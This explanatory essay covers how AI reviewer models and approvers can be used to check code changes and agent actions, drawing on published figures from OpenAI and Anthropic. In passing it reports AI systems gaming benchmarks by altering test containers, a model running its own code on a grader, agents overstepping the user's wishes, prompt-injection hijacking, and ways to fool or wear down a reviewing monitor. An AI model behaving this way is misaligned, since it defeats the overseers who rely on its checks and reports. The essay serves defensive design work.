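If a reviewer runs both versions on 40 randomly chosen real inputs and finds no difference, they can be 95% confident only that the versions differ on less than about 7% of real inputs. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 inputs. A model that picks unusual inputs may find faults much faster, but this calculation then no longer applies, so it is hard to know how much is ruled out when the model finds no difference.

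Careful human review doesn't guarantee good tests either. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues write that 93 developers screened the tasks from which OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. A year later, an audit found that the tests for 26 of the 500 accepted wrong patches.

The test environment may also differ from the deployed system. *RUIBench* includes five tasks that agents attempted both in simulation and on a real robot. Claude Code's success rate fell from 80.0% in simulation to 39.4% on the robot, and Codex's fell from 75.4% to 56.9%. The real robot had noisier measurements, and objects slipped from its grip. In software, the differences are more likely to be in data, settings and traffic. Some code is also designed to behave differently under test. The xz backdoor, for example, appeared only in certain package builds.

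Other effects appear only after the test has ended. Even the three minutes of traffic in Incident-Arena would not reveal a certificate that expires in March.

Running a change is also risky. Code from a malicious pull request can use whatever access the test machine has, perhaps to steal passwords or alter the test results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. The benchmarks ran their tests in a container that the submitted patch could modify, and accepted the output as valid. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 used a flaw in the setup to run its own code on the grader.

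A reviewer can reduce this risk by running the change in a disposable environment, without real passwords or internet access, and recording the results from outside it. But this makes the test less realistic. For example, a change to a payment system can't contact the real payment company.

### Reproducible builds

To detect some hidden effects, reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from running the change. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Several people can then build the program independently and compare their copies with the published one.

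Comparing a rebuilt file with the published one can expose code that someone added during the build, for example by breaking into the build server. If the two match, the published file came from the stated source and tools, but these may still be unsafe. Rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

The comparison also assumes that the people rebuilding the software don't share a compromised tool. If they all used Thompson's altered compiler, their copies would match and all would contain his secret password. Likewise, everyone who built ML-KEM with the same version of Clang and the same settings would get the same timing leak.

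### Signed build records

A signed build record identifies the source version, instructions and build service that produced a file. The signature lets others detect any later change to the record. A reviewer can use the record to check whether a package came from the version under review. It can also expose a claim based on the wrong version, such as the agent's report that a fix was in production, which relied on a health check of older code.

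The record is only as reliable as the system that signs it. Someone who controls that system or its signing key can produce a false record with a valid signature. An accurate record may not help either. For xz, it could have shown that Debian built its package from the project's official archive, but that archive contained the backdoor. The record protects users only if someone checks it and rejects files that don't match.

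### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification. A proof checker verifies every step, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

For the document store, the specification might require that `send_file` never runs for a user who is not on the document's list of readers. A sound proof would be impossible after the edit, because `export.py` breaks this rule. The reviewer would learn that something was wrong without having to think of testing an export by a stranger. (A failed proof attempt isn't always evidence of a fault, since the code may be correct but hard to prove.)

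The proof assumes that the specification covers everything that matters. A proof that the ML-KEM code returns the right results would not have ruled out the timing leak. A proof also relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and any libraries that it doesn't cover. In the document store, the proof would not help if the list of readers included the wrong people. Many ordinary programs have no written specification, and writing one can take a lot of work.

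### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, operators give the change to a small share of users or machines and watch how it performs before extending it to the rest. If something goes wrong, they roll back the change, restoring the previous version. A staged release can expose effects that depend on real data, settings and traffic, including some that no test environment would reproduce.

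A gradual release limits the damage only if the effects stay within the first group to receive the change. Cloudflare updated its database cluster gradually, but the faulty file from the updated part went to every machine in the network. The harm must also appear before the release reaches everyone. If the hospital's billing program calls the deleted endpoint only at night, a release that starts and finishes in one afternoon will reach everyone before the call fails.

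Operators also have to choose a measurement that would reveal the problem. After the edit to `check_access`, requests that used to end in an error would succeed, so the error rate might fall. To detect the leak, operators would need to look for documents going to people who are not on the list of readers. Restoring the old code would then stop further leaks, but it would not recover the documents already downloaded.

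## Where can a reviewer model be safely placed in a security process?

Tests, proofs and staged releases all take work, so teams will often want to rely on a reviewer model's verdict instead. They can do so more safely when the verdict names a specific problem, because a programmer can check it. For example, a programmer can open `export.py` to see whether it ignores the return value of `check_access`. A verdict of "no problems" gives the programmer nothing comparable to check, since the model may have read every caller and found them all safe, or may never have received `export.py`.

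A reviewer model is safest where people use the flaws it reports but don't rely on its clean verdicts. Someone can confirm a reported flaw by other means, so acting on it takes little trust in the model. Acting on a clean verdict takes much more trust, because confirming it means repeating the review with information the model may not have had.

### Four roles

The roles in this table differ in how much happens on the strength of a clean verdict.

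| Role | What follows the model's verdict | Cost of a false approval | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person reads the comments and decides | Small, if the person reviews as carefully as before | Reading time, and less attention to later comments |
| Finder of flaws | Someone tries to confirm each suspected flaw | The flaw stays where it was | The work of trying to confirm it |
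| Extra check that can only block | The change still needs every approval it needed before | No more harm than without the model | Delay, and pressure to get round the check |
| Sole approver | The change takes effect if the model approves | The full harm of the change | Delay, or another attempt |

OpenAI's code reviewer is an adviser. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The other comments took some time to read but did no damage. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*, when OpenAI released a Codex model that could review pull requests, it recommended the model as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review.

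GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was searching for flaws when it found the WordPress attack. If it had found nothing after six hours, WordPress would have been no less safe than before, as long as nobody took the result as proof of safety.

A reviewer model can safely be added to a company's existing checks if it can only block changes and the other checks stay as strict as they were. Suppose the existing checks miss a share m of harmful changes, and the model misses a share q of those. The share that gets through both is m × q, which can't be more than m, even if the model is useless. If the model replaces the existing checks, the share that gets through is its own miss rate across all harmful changes, which may be higher or lower than m.

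A setting can change a product's role in the review process. GitHub's Copilot only advises until an administrator lets its approval count as a required approval. If a team requires two approvals and Copilot supplies one, one person reviews the change instead of two.

### The classical standard

A sole approver does a job that computer security has traditionally given to a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed this component to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write their own programs, so a malicious user might write one that read other people's files. The reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program, and allows only those on a list of what that program's user may do.

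Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a mechanism that a program or a person can alter.
2. It must always be invoked, even when the operating system itself is asking for access.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary.

The last condition was a response to the operating systems of the time, which had more than 100,000 instructions. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate so much code. He planned to move the security decisions into one small part, so that flaws in the rest would matter less.

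Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* added a principle called fail-safe defaults, which holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. This makes designers' mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets a rule that should grant access, someone can't do their work and complains. In a system that allows access by default, forgetting a rule that should deny it lets an outsider in, and perhaps nobody finds out.

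A reviewer model is too large to meet Anderson's requirement. It has billions of parameters, and nobody can work out from them how it will judge a given change. Developers can test it on thousands of cases, but this only gives an error rate for cases of that kind, which is much less assurance than Anderson wanted.

A reviewer model only partly meets the condition on tampering. Operators can keep the model and its instructions where the agent under review can't change them. But the verdict also depends on the input, and whoever writes a change writes some of that input. In Liu and Gao's experiment, false assurances in the input made several models miss more vulnerabilities. An attacker may therefore be able to change the verdict without tampering with the model.

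The surrounding system can hold an action until the model has answered, so that the model is always invoked, and can refuse the action if the model crashes, runs out of time or returns "unclear". But the system can't provide a fail-safe default when the model confidently approves an action whose effects it couldn't observe.

The surrounding system also has weaknesses. It usually runs on an operating system far larger than the ones Anderson thought were too large to validate. But if it blocks all internet access, it blocks even requests that sound reasonable.

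### An approver at the edge of a sandbox

In April 2026, OpenAI gave a model the job of approving requests from its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can read files, edit those in a chosen directory and run local commands, but not access the internet. It has to request permission to do anything else, such as download a library. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a mode in which a separate agent answers these requests in place of the user. They kept the two agents separate because the main one is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the sandbox boundary as another obstacle.

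According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for this mode, the reviewing agent receives a shortened record of the session, with the user's messages and relevant tool results, and the exact action that Codex proposes. The reviewer can also run read-only commands to look things up, though it rarely does. It considers both the user's request and the likely damage, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. It only takes over decisions that a person would otherwise have made, and it doesn't widen the sandbox.

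The sandbox meets part of Anderson's requirement, because Codex can't cross the boundary without a review unless a user's rule allows it. Actions inside the boundary get no review. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

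Trębacz and colleagues measured how often the reviewer interferes with ordinary work and how often it catches dangerous actions. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user wanted, for instance by weakening a security setting to get a program to run. In synthetic cases where hostile text had hijacked the agent, the reviewer denied 99.3% for three kinds of attack and 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer rated most of the additional misses as not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with that rating.

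In OpenAI's comparison, the reviewer agreed 99.1% of the time with users who had approved the same kind of request. That doesn't measure accuracy, because some of those users may have approved requests they should have refused. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right.

The 90.3% figure comes from synthetic cases, which OpenAI wrote because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. The writer of such a case has to make the danger recognisable, or people couldn't agree on the right answer. The figure therefore probably measures how well the model interprets the evidence it has, and it may not apply at all to effects that leave no trace in the input.

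Repeated attempts raise the chance that a reviewer approves a harmful action. If an agent tried three versions of the action and each had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, the reviewer would approve at least one 26% of the time. With unlimited attempts, approval would be almost certain. OpenAI's software therefore interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. It also instructs the agent not to pursue the same result in another way.

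Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect systems of this class to provide one. They warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests to leave the sandbox, and 100 of the requested actions are harmful. These numbers are invented, but the approval and denial rates below come from OpenAI.

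| | Harm visible in the input | Harm invisible in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions denied | 90 | 1 |
| Harmful actions approved | 10 | 99 |
| Harmless actions denied | 899 | 899 |

A reviewer with 90.3% recall approves about 10 of 100 harmful actions when its input shows the harm. If the harmful actions give it the same input as ordinary ones, it must deny both at the same rate, about 0.9%, so it approves about 99 of the 100.

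Before review, 1 in 1,000 of these actions is harmful. Among approved actions, the rate falls to about 1 in 10,000 when the harm is visible to the reviewer, but stays at 1 in 1,000 when it is not.

At a real company, the reviewer would have the means to recognise some harmful actions but not others. If it had no means of recognising 20 out of 100, about 28 would pass, because it would approve those 20 and misread about eight of the other 80. A model that never misread anything would still approve the 20.

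The calculation also excludes actions taken inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not receive. At the proportions in OpenAI's snapshot, there would be about 1.3 million of these actions for every 100,000 requests.

### Comparable figures from Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the closest published figures, for the check that allows or stops actions in Claude Code. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real overeager actions that employees had denied or that Anthropic had flagged afterwards. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

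These real cases show more about how an approver fails than synthetic ones do. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the check, which had access to this request, misinterpreted it as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the history of a branch. Anthropic tried other prompts but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

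In other cases the evidence is missing because Anthropic withholds tool results from the check. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

The check's two stages show how operators can trade one kind of error for the other. A quick first stage answers yes or no, and a slower second stage reasons about anything the first one flags. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose the two-stage version, which interrupts people less.

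More information later improved the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave the check more facts, including whether a push goes to a public or private repository. A push that is routine when it goes to the team's private repository can be a leak when it goes to a public one. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had also added rules for handling sensitive data, so the new facts may not account for the whole improvement.

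Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products against hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test is therefore decent evidence that Auto-review helps, but it provides very little evidence about Anthropic's check, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

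### The case for letting models approve

A model approver may replace a person who was not reviewing very carefully. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

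The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only slightly more than the 937 that the check stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so they were less effective where the check failed.

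This is strong evidence against relying on frequent prompts, although the testers had no stake in the project and Anthropic was testing its own product. It is weaker evidence for relying on the model, because the commands were clearly dangerous from their text. The study didn't test whether people or the model would notice that a harmless-looking command was about to delete the only copy of something.

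People also switch protections off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do. Users who do approve commands one at a time may not understand them. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of psychological acceptability, which says that a protection must be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely. A model that approves 99% of requests may be safer in practice than a stricter rule that users soon disable.

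Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The model could grade only harm that was apparent from the session.

In their earlier account of code review at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues argue that coding agents produce more code than people can thoroughly check. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that a person who has to approve every command becomes the bottleneck when agents work for hours or in parallel. Automatic approval may also leave more code to review later, since auto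 mode users at the teams and enterprises that adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests.

All this supports using a model where the realistic alternative is a tired person or no check, but not as a replacement for a careful reviewer who knows the system. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high and the change affects production infrastructure.

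### Over-reliance on clean reviews

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn of the opposite mistake, over-reliance. They call it a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety when it is only one layer of defence.

One reason for caution is that their reviewer doesn't report everything it suspects. They want it to make a comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

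```
P(correct) × cost saved  −  cost of checking  −  P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

In an invented example, a bug would take 300 minutes to repair later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes in distraction and lost confidence. If the reviewer's suspicion has a 20% chance of being right, the comment saves 34 minutes on average. If the chance is 5%, the comment loses 14 minutes on average, so a reviewer acting as an adviser should leave it out. But a 5% chance of a serious flaw may be far too high for code that protects customers' documents, and the programmer sees the same clean review as if the reviewer had suspected nothing.

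Over-reliance on a reviewer model does the most damage when a change's harmful effects are outside the model's input. Suppose careful human reviewers would catch 50 of 100 such changes by asking colleagues or looking at logs. If the model's clean reviews lead them to relax and catch only 20, 80 harmful changes get through instead of 50. A good model might more than make up for the lost attention on flaws visible in the diff, but it can't make up for any of it on these changes.

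The extra check that can only block therefore carries a little more risk than the formula m × q gives, because m can rise once people know the model is there. OpenAI has seen encouraging signs so far. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer cases in which a merged change later needed a bug fix.

### Advice from government agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US civilian cyber security agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published guidance on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent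 plausible but false information. They also warn that operators who depend on AI can miss whatever it misses, and that false alarms distract people and can lead to further errors.

"Safety" in that guidance means physical safety. The guidance would be relevant if a model were the only check on changes to a dam's control software, but it isn't a general rule against letting models approve code.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance from May 2026 on AI agents in general. CISA (2026) announced it jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance explains that an agent inherits the vulnerabilities of the language model at its core, including its openness to hostile instructions. This applies equally to an agent that reviews other agents.

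The agencies want a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high". Cybersecurity Dive reports that their examples are system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. They also advise organisations to put reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency. Auto-review fits this advice badly in one respect, because it takes over decisions about network requests from people. Most of these requests are trivial and would be exempt under the agencies' condition, but someone has to decide in advance which ones are not trivial.

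Australia's advice was similar. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to use AI agents in cyber defence, starting with lower-risk tasks, minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. In August, after an agent behaved in an unintended way, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to avoid giving agents broad decision-making authority and to have a person review and approve their actions.

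A person asked to approve every action soon approves nearly all of them, so human approval is most useful when it is rare. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of plans. Plans give people more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that users think about a decision when it is large and infrequent.

### Design rules

Operators should limit an agent's permissions with controls outside the reviewer model. In the illustrative calculation, 99 of 100 invisible harms passed review, so the protection against them has to work without recognising them. An agent without the password for the production database can't delete it, however harmless its request looks. Saltzer and Schroeder called this least privilege, meaning each program gets only the permissions its job requires.

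The limits have to be narrow to be useful. OpenAI advises users to allow a precise command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than everything that starts with `python`. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. Anthropic's auto mode goes further and sets aside any rule that would let an agent run arbitrary code without a check.

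Claims about a change should come with evidence that the change's author didn't write. Liu and Gao's results suggest that a model may not check a claim even when it can. The system can run the tests itself and give the reviewer the output, or attach the access logs for an endpoint that the author calls unused. Anthropic's check follows this rule when it receives the repository's status before a `git reset --hard`.

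The verdict should state what the reviewer did not inspect. For the edit to `check_access`, it might read: "No problem found in `permissions.py`. Callers not examined. Code not run." A fixed rule could then refuse automatic approval whenever a change alters an access check and nobody has examined the callers. This would give the review a fail-safe default, much as the "unclear" verdict does in Kachroo and colleagues' assessor. Ordinary software should compile the list of what wasn't inspected from the record of files the model opened, because Zhu and Pu found that models don't reliably notice what they lack. The list will still be incomplete, since it can't include the hospital's billing program if nobody at the company knows the program exists.

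Irreversible actions should need another check. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys held by different people so that no single mistake or deception is enough to open it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which publishes the government's technology standards, asks agencies to provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions. Anthropic doesn't let its model make a few decisions of this kind. The check in auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

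The second check should also have different information from the first. Two models that receive the same diff will both approve a change whose harm isn't visible in it. The testers who saw only the text of a command caught six of the 116 commands that Anthropic's check had missed. A person who knows the system can add new information, and so can a staged release. For a deletion, the second check could be a short program that blocks the deletion until it has restored the latest backup on another machine and found the records there.
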